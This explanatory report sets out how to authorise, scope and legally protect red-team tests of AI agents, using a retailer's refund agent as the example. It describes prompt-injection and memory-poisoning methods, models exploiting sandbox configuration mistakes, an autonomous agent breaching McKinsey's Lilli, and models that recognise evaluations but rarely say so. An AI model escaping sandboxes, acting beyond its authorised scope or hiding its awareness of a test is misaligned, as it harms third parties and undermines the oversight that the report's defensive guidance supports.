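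Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These results are moderately reassuring about the sandbox software but less so about how people configure it, and they come from Anthropic checking its own work, mostly with automated monitors.

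*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 October 2026, reports tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how the institute designs its evaluations and their environments. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI had said in its August report that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges.

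According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has announced a review of how outside organisations test its models. The review will focus on higher-risk evaluations and cover requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

The Australian guidance followed in November. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it for organisations that assess models' cyber capabilities or want to use agents in cyber defence. It concentrates on tests where the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where someone has reduced the model's safeguards, and it is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. Besides shutdown drills and revocable credentials, its key actions include working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and improving later tests with lessons from past incidents.

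The Australian and Anthropic documents largely agree but differ in emphasis. Anthropic gives more detail on preventing an escape, including having the model attack its own sandbox. The directorate focuses more on how operators respond when something goes wrong, and it includes a shutdown drill that Anthropic's list for partners lacks. Anthropic also wants the limits written into every prompt, which is consistent with the Australian warning as long as the prompt is only one of several barriers. A team that has to choose should probably start with the network block and the drill, which are quick to set up and don't depend on how the model behaves.

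### What the controls cost

The published figures come from organisations much larger than the retailer. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during the effort that began in April, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. That work covered the whole company, so it doesn't show how much effort securing a test environment takes. Anthropic also admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It lost the use of its higher-risk training environments as well when they were later suspended.

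About nine weeks after the incident, the AI Security Institute announced that most evaluations could resume. Several teams had worked on the changes, which the institute describes as the first phase. During that time, the institute also missed testing on models that developers were still improving.

The retailer's main expense would be staff time. An engineer might need several days to set up separate accounts, a vault and a short address list, and perhaps an hour or two for the checks before each round. Live monitoring costs more because a second model has to review everything the first one does and somebody has to answer the alerts. A retailer with one simple agent could reasonably settle for fixed rules and a tester who watches the runs.

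Isolation also makes the test less realistic. An attacking agent that can't download its usual tools may look weaker than it is, which is partly why the AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed internet access. If the retailer's agent normally checks a courier's website, the team can put a saved copy of the site inside the test environment, but it will soon be out of date. AISI also points out that an agent can work out that it is in a test if the environment has been stripped too bare. The retailer therefore has reason to block connections at the network's edge and leave the inside of its copy of the shop as full and untidy as the real one.

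## What written approval must say, and who can give it

Technical barriers limit what a test can reach, but the tester also needs the system owner's consent to carry it out. That consent is the legal difference between a tester who attacks the retailer's refund agent and a criminal who does much the same things. Written approval records the consent in a signed statement from someone entitled to give it, and specifies which systems the tester may attack and who is responsible for any damage. If the retailer's security staff notice the attack, they can check it against the approval to see whether it comes from the tester or a real intruder.

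### What the law requires

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. The Act protects any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, in practice nearly every computer on the internet. The basic offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the person acted for private financial gain, which could apply to a paid tester.

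Causing damage is a separate offence. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, so planting a false note in an agent's memory could count as damage. A tester therefore needs permission to alter the agent's memory as well as to use the agent.

Congress did not define "without authorization", but the Department of Justice's policy *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, last updated in May 2022, covers when federal prosecutors bring charges. They will not charge someone with unauthorised access if a person with the authority to allow the access had done so, or if the defendant did not know the facts that made it unauthorised. They should also decline to prosecute good-faith security research, which means testing solely to find or fix flaws while taking care to avoid harm.

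The policy also separates crimes from breaches of contract. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were free to see. Under the department's policy, computer code or settings must generally set those limits. A contract can set them only if it bars the person from particular files or accounts in all circumstances, and permission does not end automatically when someone breaks a condition.

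Suppose the retailer allows 1,000 test runs and the tester carries out 1,200. The tester has broken the contract, but the department would not treat the last 200 runs as hacking for that reason alone. If the retailer had withdrawn its permission in writing after run 1,000, and the tester had read the message and continued, the department would treat the later runs as unauthorised. An order to stop should therefore be written and unambiguous.

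The policy guides federal prosecutors only, and defendants can't enforce it in court. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue under the Act, though the losses must usually reach $5,000 within a year. If a test strays into the payment company's live systems, the cost of investigating counts towards the $5,000.

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to any program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control access of that kind or has consent from someone who is. Consent to read order records therefore doesn't cover changing them, and a retailer can't consent on behalf of a payment company.

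The UK government announced plans in May 2026 to add a legal defence for security researchers. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plans expected the defence to cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to hold an accreditation that about 300 people have, carry out the tests personally and stop as soon as they found a weakness. The plans did not address tests by AI agents. Until the law changes, researchers without consent depend on prosecutors' discretion. One researcher said a senior police officer had advised them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A tester with valid consent doesn't need the defence, so the reform matters little to a firm the retailer hires.

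Neither law requires consent to be in writing, but a written record provides proof, which is especially useful because both laws depend partly on what the tester knew. A contract can add duties that the criminal law does not impose, such as keeping to certain hours or paying for damage. Good practice includes further steps, such as giving the night staff a number to call. In 2019, two testers in Iowa went to jail even though they had an authorisation letter with them.

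### The arrests in Iowa

The Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract allowed testers to impersonate staff and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or tamper with alarms. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, Coalfire testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited for the police and showed the deputies a letter listing the names and phone numbers of state employees who could confirm the job. The deputies called some of those employees and seemed satisfied.

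Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. One contact on the letter had not answered, and another said he didn't believe the testers had permission for physical intrusions. The testers had used a plastic cutting board on the lock, and Leonard considered this forcing a door. They spent nearly 24 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail. They faced felony burglary charges, which the authorities later reduced to trespass. Prosecutors dropped the case on 30 January 2020.

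The underlying problem was that the client did not control the building. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary of a hearing, notes that the courthouse also housed county offices and that the sheriff's office guarded it. Nobody had told the county about the test. Court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this for the 2019 contract. Coalfire drafted that contract, and the Judicial Branch's lawyers did not review it.

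The court administrators hired an outside law firm to investigate. According to the Associated Press (2019), the firm found the contract ambiguous and the testing programme poorly supervised, but found no ill intent. It concluded that the courts appeared to have authority over security in their own areas of a courthouse, but that their authority over the rest of the building was unclear.

The testers and the courts also disagree about the permitted hours. Court officials told the senators that tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed their approval and that they knew of no such request. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) maintains that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. A line in the letter stating the permitted hours would probably have prevented this dispute.

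The testers sued Dallas County and Leonard, and settled on 21 January 2026 for $600,000, according to their lawyer (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports the same sum and says Leonard insisted that only he could authorise such work in the courthouse. De Mercurio and Wynn wrote that the settlement confirms their work was authorised, but the terms Diaz describes are that the county paid and the testers ended their lawsuit. Neither the settlement nor the dropped charges decided whether the Judicial Branch could approve a break-in at a county building. The Judicial Branch also had legal immunity, so the testers could not hold their client responsible in court.

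Iowa's chief justice, Mark Cady, changed the rules within a month of the arrests. He banned physical break-ins and entry outside business hours, which makes the tests less realistic because burglars can break in at any time. His other changes would suit most organisations. A lawyer must review each contract, the court administrator must approve it personally, and sheriffs and building security must be consulted. According to Raccoon Valley Radio, contracts must also state precisely what testers may and may not do.

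Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that when a client's security chief asks for a test of certain network addresses, the firm would typically consider that enough approval. That is risky with an AI agent, whose tools may connect to several companies' systems. A retailer's head of security, for example, can approve attacks on the agent's instructions, its memory and the tools the retailer built, but not on the systems of the payment company, courier, platform or model provider, which have their own rules on testing. Whoever prepares the approval should list who controls each system behind the agent, then either get that party's permission or replace the system with a mock.

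### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement turn a general permission into terms that testers can follow. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing, Special Publication 800-115, includes a template for them. The template was written for ordinary computer networks, but most of the items also apply to agents.

The template starts with the purpose, scope, assumptions and risks of the test. The retailer's purpose might be to find out whether an outsider can obtain an undeserved refund or another customer's address. Describing the risks lets the signer know what they are accepting. A later part identifies the target systems. AWS treats this as a precondition for each assessment and recommends naming what is excluded as well as included. Exclusions matter for an agent because a tester may not know which systems each tool can reach.

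The next items cover people, dates, places and equipment. The rules name the testers and give contacts on both sides. As the Iowa case showed, a contact is useful only if they answer the phone and know what the client approved, so the testers should call each one before they start. The rules also list the network addresses the testers will use, so that defenders can recognise the testers' traffic.

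If the retailer wants to know whether its security staff would notice an attack, it can't warn all of them, but it can tell one or two senior people, who keep the approval and can call off the response. In Iowa, the client asked Coalfire not to tell the police, and state officials didn't tell them either. McAndrew said afterwards that the firm would probably insist on telling the police in future tests of public bodies.

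The template also covers communication during the test, including when to halt and what to do if a real attacker appears. It then sets out the permitted methods; the retailer might allow injections in delivery notes but forbid testers from phoning employees under a false name. Rules on data handling specify where the testers keep transcripts, who may read them and when to delete them. The last parts cover the report and the signatures of the test leader and a senior manager of the organisation.

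### Terms that agents require

Permission to "test the refund agent" leaves open what the agent may do, because the model chooses its own actions. The approval should therefore list each tool and what the agent may do with it, and exclude all others. For example, the approval might let the agent request refunds of any size from the payment company's test service, but not run commands. It should also cover credentials that the agent finds. After the PocketOS accident, the safest rule is to report them without using them.

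Spending needs two limits. One covers the real money the agent may move, which should be zero on a test copy. The other covers the cost of the test itself, mainly the model provider's charges. If a run normally costs 30 cents, 1,000 runs cost $300, but an injection that traps the agent in a loop could spend that much in one run. It is therefore useful to cap each run as well as the total. Messages need a limit on their number and a list of permitted recipients. Software outside the agent should enforce all these limits.

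The approval should state the number of runs because more runs carry a greater risk of an accident, and a manager who has accepted the risk of 300 runs has not accepted the risk of 3,000.

The approval should also say who will clean the agent's memory, when, and how they will check the result. They should save a copy of the memory as evidence before restoring the snapshot, and do the same for any agent that received notes from the one under test. The testers should record the exact model version with every run, because some providers update a model without changing its name, and some of the results may then describe a different agent.

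Any of these details can change during a test. A rule that each new model needs a new approval would have prompted the UK AI Security Institute to reconsider open internet access sooner. But if every small correction needs a manager's signature, testers will be tempted to make changes without asking. One solution is to let the test leader make and record changes that only narrow the test, such as removing a tool. The signer would have to agree in writing to adding a tool, a data source, an outside address or more runs, or to changing the model or its instructions.

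### A sample approval for the refund agent

> 1. The retailer's head of security authorises Dana Cole and Luis Ortega, of the testing firm, to attack the test copy of the refund agent from 11 to 15 January 2027, between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. New York time.
> 2. They may attack the agent's instructions, memory and tools, the test copy of the billing agent, and the mock warehouse, accounts and email systems. The agents may send refund requests to the payment company's test service, within that company's rules.
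> 3. They may not attack the live shop, its employees or any system not listed in clause 2. They may not use real customers' data.
> 4. They may place injections in customer messages and delivery notes, and false notes in the agents' memory. If the testers or an agent finds a credential, the testers must report it within an hour and must not use it.
> 5. The limits are 1,000 runs, 50 tool calls per run, and model charges of $5 per run and $500 in total. The agents may make no real refunds. They may send up to 2,000 emails, all to addresses on the retailer's test domain.
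> 6. This approval applies to the model version, instructions and tool list in the attachment. Changing any of these, or raising a limit in clause 5, needs a new signature. The test leader may remove a tool without one, but must record the change.
> 7. The testers must stop at once if a real refund occurs, an email goes outside the test domain, an agent contacts an unlisted system, or the head of security or her deputy asks them to. Both have read these terms, and their mobile numbers are in the attachment.
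> 8. After the last run, the testers save the evidence, restore both agents' memories from the snapshot of 8 January and check in a new session that no planted note remains. The retailer then cancels the test keys. The testers delete their transcripts after 90 days.
>
> Signed and dated by the head of security and by Dana Cole, test leader.

This approval doesn't replace the contract between the two companies, which should cover liability, insurance and payment. The head of security can't give permission on the payment company's behalf, so the retailer must confirm before signing that the payment company allows this use of its test service. A test on the live shop would need further approvals.

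### Agreed duties in AI red teaming

Terms of this kind are well established in cyber red teaming, but researchers seldom describe them in work on AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared which stages of a test were mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, all taken from an earlier review. None of the AI papers mentioned the pre-engagement stage, in which testers and owners agree on the rules. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

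Sinha and colleagues propose duties for the owner and the testers. The owner should define the scope and the results it wants, give reasonable legal protection to good-faith testers, and let them publish weaknesses after a grace period. The testers should stay within the rules and report weaknesses through the agreed channel. Both should agree on who will inform other companies that may have the same weakness. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed it. Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented.

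The paper is a position paper with no new survey of testers or their contracts, so it offers little evidence of actual practice. An academic who attacks a model on their own computer needs no permission and has no rules of engagement to describe. A firm that tests a bank's agent may sign detailed terms and publish nothing. The count therefore measures what researchers write about, and testers may agree on terms more often than it suggests.

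Sinha and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that AI is so different from other software that cyber red teaming habits would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whether through the model or the software around it. That reply is convincing for agents, which can move money and change records like other business software. The incidents of 2026 also support the call for agreed terms. Anthropic and Irregular had a misunderstanding about whether a test environment had internet access, and a pre-engagement agreement is the natural place to settle such questions.

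### Giving the agent its scope

An attacking agent can follow the limits in a written approval only if someone includes them in its prompt. Under Anthropic's rules for testing partners, the scope in each prompt covers the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Partners should phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

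Telling an agent that it has no internet access can mislead it if the claim is false. Suppose an attacking agent believes the claim, and then a company's website responds to its request. The agent may conclude that the website must be part of the exercise and is therefore a permitted target. An agent instructed to stay off the internet should stop if the website appears to be on the internet, even if it isn't sure.

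A trusted claim that a website is simulated can outweigh evidence that it is real. Suppose the claim leads the agent to put the chance that the website is real at only 1 in 100. The agent then notices signs that are 20 times as likely on a real website as on a simulated one. The odds that the website is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17 per cent, so the agent would still consider it probably simulated. If the agent had started at even odds, the same signs would have raised the probability to about 95 per cent.

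Models don't necessarily weigh evidence this way. Anthropic says only that the false claim may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real, and its later experiments suggest that the claim can't fully explain what happened. In those experiments, reminders about scope also soon lost their effect, so a testing firm could have its harness repeat the scope throughout a long run.

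For the firm that tests the refund agent, the attacking agent's prompt might include these lines:

> Attack only the test refund agent and the test billing agent. You should not contact any other system, even if you can reach it. If you find a password or key, report it and do not use it. If a target may belong to someone else, or you cannot complete the task within these limits, stop and report.

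The refund agent's test copy shouldn't receive these lines, because it needs the same instructions as the live agent. Network rules, permissions and the monitor have to keep it within scope instead. It can keep any limit the live agent also has, such as a rule to email only the customer whose order it is handling. If the testers find that an extra instruction makes the agent safer, the retailer can add it to the live agent too and test the new version under a new approval.

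## Permission from platform and model providers

Approval from the retailer's head of security doesn't cover systems that belong to other companies. The refund agent may depend on a platform provider such as ServiceNow, a model company and a separate login provider, and each decides what testers may do on its systems.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce product that connects a company's systems, limits penetration tests because they can interfere with other customers. Under its *Run Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Tests*, customers may attack only their own "workers", the machines that run their connections. They must first give the worker a fixed network address, because otherwise the address could change during the test and the tester might attack someone else's worker.

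ServiceNow's *Subscription Service Agreement* (2022) similarly bars customers from accessing or disabling any data, software or network of ServiceNow or a third party, except their own instance. If a tester's injection makes the agent call a ServiceNow service outside that instance, the retailer could be in breach even though the tester never contacted the service directly. The agreement also bars customers from bypassing access controls or running harmful code. Both are ordinary parts of a penetration test, so the retailer needs permission even to attack its own instance.

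### ServiceNow's customer programme

ServiceNow describes its Customer Penetration Testing Program as the only approved way to test an instance. The customer files a request in the support portal. ServiceNow's security team then checks that the customer has met the conditions, mainly that the instance has the recommended security settings. ServiceNow also wants the instance to run the latest patched version of a supported release and have the High Security Plugin, a set of stricter settings, switched on. Meeting the conditions and scheduling the test can take a few weeks.

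Once the team is satisfied, it gives the customer a web address to test. The customer or a firm it hires carries out the attacks and checks the findings. ServiceNow reviews any finding that comes with steps to reproduce it and replies within 10 days. It doesn't read raw scanner output, because all scanning tools raise false alarms.

A later reply in the forum thread *How Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Testing (VAPT) is Done in ServiceNow*, started by Bill (2023), states that customers may test a sub-production (test) instance and that ServiceNow permits no security testing outside its programme. ServiceNow states the same rules in its own articles.

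The programme keeps ServiceNow from mistaking the test for an attack, and customers often learn from it that newer security features are off in their instance. But the settings check can make the results too favourable. If the retailer tightens its test instance to qualify but not its live one, the results are weak evidence of the live agent's security. The retailer should make the same changes in both.

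Forum members, including Bill and ersureshbe, often mention a limit of one test a year. ersureshbe adds that the test may last up to 25 days and that customers have another 30 days to submit findings. Under the contract's *Data Security Addendum* (2020), ServiceNow allowed one test per calendar year and charged a fee for any extra tests it agreed to. The November 2025 version, in ServiceNow's terms for US public-sector customers, contains no yearly limit. However, it requires customers to follow the current testing policy and accept a separate test agreement, and either document could contain a limit. ServiceNow shows the policy only to customers with a support account.

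Under the 2022 agreement, the addendum in force when a customer places an order applies until that subscription ends, so two customers could have different testing limits on the same day. A limit of one test a year would be awkward for the retailer, which may change the agent's model or instructions several times a year. It would have to save its test for the most important change or ask for more tests.

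### Asking to test an agent

ServiceNow's testing clause covers applications that store the customer's data and doesn't mention AI agents. In July 2025 a forum member asked how to test Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, without going through the normal screens (ubhimani, 2025, *Penetrating testing on NowAssist skills*). One member replied that this needs ServiceNow's explicit approval, and thought customers could request it for a test instance. Another recommended Now Assist Guardian, which detects offensive prompts but doesn't settle whether testing is permitted. Neither appeared to be speaking for ServiceNow, so a customer should get the answer from the company in writing.

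Permission can also differ between a provider's products. ServiceNow's *Lightstep Addendum* excludes Lightstep, a monitoring service, from the usual terms on customer testing. ServiceNow also excludes the central environment that receives data from customers who use its log-export service. If the retailer's test instance exports its logs, the text of every test attack may go to that environment, which the testers have no permission to test.

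The request should therefore describe what the agent will do as well as what the testers will do. For the refund agent, it might include these lines:

> We want to test the refund agent on our test instance. Testers will place instructions in customer messages and order records to make the agent misuse its tools. The attached list names each tool and the service it contacts. Please confirm in writing that your approval covers the agent, its memory and its calls to the language model, and tell us whose permission we need for anything your approval does not cover.

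The customer may not know who supplies the agent's model. If the model is built into the platform, the platform provider probably holds the contract with the model company. If the customer connects its own account, the model company's terms bind the customer directly.

A customer can also ask for the results of the provider's own tests. ServiceNow hires outside firms to test the platform for each major release and gives customers summaries. Salesforce's *External Security Assessments* lists a summary for Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, dated 3 November 2026. These summaries describe the tests and their scope, but no weaknesses. The retailer can use them to check whether someone has tested the shared software, but not whether its own instructions and permissions are safe.

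### How the providers compare

Auth0, a service that handles logins for other companies' applications, asks for more detail than most providers. Under its *Penetration Testing Policy*, customers with a paid plan may test with prior approval if they give at least seven days' notice, but not while Auth0 has frozen changes to its systems. They needn't notify Auth0 of a test that stays within their own infrastructure. In *How Submit a Penetration Test Request for Self-Service & Enterprise Subscription*, Auth0 asks for the tools, the source addresses, the number of requests per second and two contacts who are available throughout the test.

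Testers can easily underestimate an agent's request rate. The sample approval in the previous section allowed 1,000 runs of up to 50 tool calls each, or up to 50,000 calls in all. Spread over five nine-hour days, that is about one call every three seconds. If the testers ran them all in parallel within an hour, the rate would be about 14 calls per second, and a login service that checked each call might flag the burst as an attack.

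Ping Identity, which sells a similar service, permits penetration tests in staging and acceptance-testing environments but not in development or production. It requires written consent, an approved test plan and two weeks' notice. Its *Identity Cloud penetration testing and load testing policy* also forbids customers to authorise an outside firm without that consent, so a customer can break the policy before any testing starts. By contrast, the US government's hosting service cloud.gov only requires customers to send a notice and doesn't issue approvals, according to its *Penetration and load test notification*.

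The large cloud companies have also long allowed customers to test what they rent. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests on Azure, its cloud service, in June 2017. AWS later did the same for a list of its services, and Google Cloud customers don't need to ask either. These companies mostly rent out computing capacity, so a customer can test its own machines without touching the provider's application, whereas ServiceNow's customers are testing ServiceNow's own software.

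Salesforce's rules are less clear. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company tells researchers to use a trial or developer edition wherever one is available, and always to use test accounts. MuleSoft customers may begin testing without notifying Salesforce, but must follow its Security Assessment Agreement. MuleSoft also asks them to report findings with the confirmation number of an assessment "approved by Salesforce", which seems inconsistent with not requiring notice. Salesforce Ben, a trade publication, warns that tests on production need approval and that Salesforce may restrict customers who test without it. MuleSoft's rule on notice may not extend to other Salesforce products, so a customer would be wise to get confirmation before testing an Agentforce agent.

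| Provider and date of rules | Where customers may test | Approval or notice | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, November 2025 | Test instance | Request and test agreement | Only through the customer programme |
| Salesforce, undated | Trial or developer edition where available | Separate rules for customers' assessments | No access to others' data, denial of service or deception of staff |
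| MuleSoft, undated | Customer's own workers | No notice, but an agreement applies | No other platform services |
| Auth0, mid-2026 | Customer's own account | Approval and 7 days' notice | Paid plans only; no tests during change freezes |
| Ping Identity, 2024 | Staging and acceptance testing | Written consent and 2 weeks' notice | No production tests or denial of service |
| cloud.gov, undated | Customer's own application | Notice only | Must follow cloud.gov's testing terms |
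| AWS, as of 2025 | Customer's own resources on listed services | Neither | No flooding or denial of service |
| Microsoft Azure, as of 2025 | Customer's own resources | Neither | No denial of service or testing of other customers' resources |
| Google Cloud, as of 2025 | Customer's own projects | Neither | Must not affect other customers |

The testing rules of ServiceNow, Salesforce and MuleSoft don't mention AI agents. Most of the limits in the table concern traffic that could slow a shared service or reach another customer. A prompt injection in a delivery note needs very little traffic, and the harm comes from what the agent does next. A tester can therefore obey every request limit and still have the agent send email through the provider's mail server. Ping Identity's rules prohibit this because they don't allow customers to use its built-in mail server during tests.

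### Model providers' terms

Model providers restrict attacks on their models. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 barred users from bypassing its safety measures. Google's generative AI policy of the same month barred users from manipulating a model into breaking Google's rules, though Google could make exceptions for scientific or educational work. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy forbade using jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) or prompt injection to obtain harmful output without Anthropic's authorisation. The companies revise these terms often, so testers need to read the version in force when they start.

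Most attacks on the refund agent aren't meant to produce the kind of output these rules mainly cover. An injection that obtains a $5,000 refund breaks the retailer's own rule, but the model produces only a request to a payment tool. Ready-made collections of attacks are more likely to cause a problem, because they may also include prompts for malware or weapon instructions. The retailer would learn little about refunds from those prompts and can leave them out. If it wants to test them, it should ask the model provider first.

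A provider that suspects abuse can block prompts, suspend a key or close the account. If the test copy and the live agent share an account, a suspension also stops the shop's customer service. A separate account for testing reduces that risk, but the provider may still treat both accounts as one customer, so it also helps to tell the provider about the test beforehand. A suspension during the test can also spoil the results, because every later attack fails once the model stops answering.

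These rules are more likely to affect an attacking agent because its task is hacking. The model may refuse the task, or the provider may block it, if the usual safeguards are on. To use a model with reduced safeguards, the testing firm needs the provider's agreement and may have to accept conditions like those Anthropic set for its evaluation partners in August 2026.

### Disclosure policies, bounties and safe harbours

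Researchers with no contract have to rely on a company's published policies. A disclosure policy explains how to report a weakness and may also describe what testing is allowed. A bug bounty adds payment. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

Some policies only invite reports. The security firm NCC Group says its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is "not an invitation to actively scan our applications or systems" and asks people not to use automated scanners. Salesforce encourages researchers to look for weaknesses and pledges not to take legal action against those who follow its policy, even if they break in. But they may not access other people's data, so the pledge would not cover a researcher who retrieved a real customer's address to prove that an agent leaks addresses.

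A company can make such a promise only for itself. The *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* of BCG, another large consultancy, exclude third parties' systems and data from the safe harbour. That exclusion covers much of what an agent can reach. If a researcher's injection made a BCG agent call a supplier's service, the supplier could object regardless of BCG's promise.

Few large companies seem to explicitly invite testing. A survey by diostatus (2026) found that only 1 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, had a full safe harbour that explicitly invites testing. The figure is rough because diostatus graded only 22 of the companies directly from their policy text. Amazon received a low grade for offering only a contact address, although the quoted text also links to a disclosure programme for AWS.

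Bug bounties for AI have differed in what they cover, so the same injection could earn a reward from one company and fall outside another's rules. OpenAI's programme, launched in 2023, excluded jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many subjects. Google's AI programme, launched in October 2025, paid for attacks that made a product change a victim's account or data, but not for jailbreaks alone. HackerOne runs such programmes for many companies, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* require researchers to follow each programme's own scope and conditions.

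A general safe harbour may not protect AI research. HackerOne records separately whether a programme offers its standard safe harbour and whether it offers one for AI, so researchers should check for both. Even under both, a provider could keep its promise not to sue but still end the research by closing the researcher's account for breaking its usage rules.

### The breach of McKinsey's Lilli

On 28 February 2026 an AI agent from CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack with no credentials, no inside knowledge and no human involved while it ran. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those was open to SQL injection, in which text sent to a website runs as a database command.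 Within two hours, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and change the whole production database. It also read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. By CodeWall's account, McKinsey's head of security replied and the company closed the open endpoints the next day. CodeWall published its post on 9 March. Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the flaw and said the company had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential client information.

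CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be true. CodeWall writes that 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were accessible, which doesn't mean they were opened. McKinsey's denial covers client information but not employees' search histories. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, finds the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how much the agent retrieved. CodeWall also had a reason to make the breach sound large, because it was looking for customers.

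The agent chose its target less independently than CodeWall's post suggests. According to the post, the agent proposed McKinsey and cited its public disclosure policy. But CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that he had asked a model to find high-profile organisations with such policies. Price had therefore decided that having a policy made a company a suitable target.

Price also told The Stack that following the policy "(in our view) counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He said CodeWall had asked for safe harbour when it reported the flaw, and that McKinsey's team had corrected the post and agreed on a publication date. This cooperation suggests that McKinsey did not want a dispute, but it came after the attack, so it can't show that McKinsey had permitted the attack. The request for safe harbour also suggests that CodeWall was not certain it already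 had that protection.

McKinsey has not publicly said whether it considered the test authorised. Its statement refers to "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party", which literally includes CodeWall among the unauthorised, though the wording may just be loose. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* also calls the access unauthorised, but that is an editor's description, not a legal finding.

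A published policy can give permission if it invites testing, covers the system and allows the methods used. McKinsey's policy is on HackerOne, but neither CodeWall's post nor The Stack's report shows that it covered Lilli's production systems. The independent commentary also questions this, and adds that a disclosure policy is not blanket permission to explore a production database. CodeWall's test would clearly have violated terms like NCC Group's, and reading employees' search histories would alone have been enough to lose protection under terms like Salesforce's. CodeWall's claim to explicit authorisation is therefore unproven, and the existence of a policy doesn't support it.

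Even a broad policy from McKinsey might not have covered everything the agent found, because McKinsey could authorize attacks on its own database but not on OpenAI's systems. CodeWall reports that Lilli passed files and messages through outside AI services, and that the agent found references to more than 266,000 document stores at OpenAI.

The retailer can spare researchers this uncertainty by naming its refund agent in its own disclosure policy. It could offer them a test copy with invented customers, list the tools they may attack, and say whether they may use automated agents. If the retailer doesn't want anyone to test the live shop, it should say so in the first few lines of the policy, where researchers or their agents are most likely to read it.

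## When live systems are tested, and under what conditions

A company that bars outsiders from its live systems may still have reasons to test those systems itself. Results from a test copy apply to the live agent only to the extent that the two match, and some differences show up only in tests on the live system.

### What a copy can miss

The retailer's invented orders may omit an important quirk of the real ones, such as old orders with no price recorded, for which the live agent might refund whatever the customer claims to have paid. An engineer may have given the live payment key more permissions last month and forgotten to update the copy. Someone in accounts may have set up a rule forwarding every refund confirmation to a supplier, without telling the engineers who built the copy.

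People's reactions are the hardest part of a live system to reproduce in a copy. Even if a test on a copy shows that an attack obtains dozens of refunds in one night, testers still don't know whether the finance team would notice them by morning, or whether the employee who handles large refunds would, at the end of a shift, approve one without checking it.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also notice that it is in a copy. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about where it came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A random test transcript outscored a random real one between 76 per cent of the time (for Gemini 2.5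 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89 per cent (for Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did better in all three commercial families, so models released since are probably better still.

The researchers asked the models directly, so the study shows what models can recognise, not how often they think about it unprompted. Models that recognise a test seldom mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six openly available models all distinguished internally between tests and real use. A tester who searches transcripts for remarks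 such as "this looks like a test" will therefore probably miss most cases in which a model recognises one.

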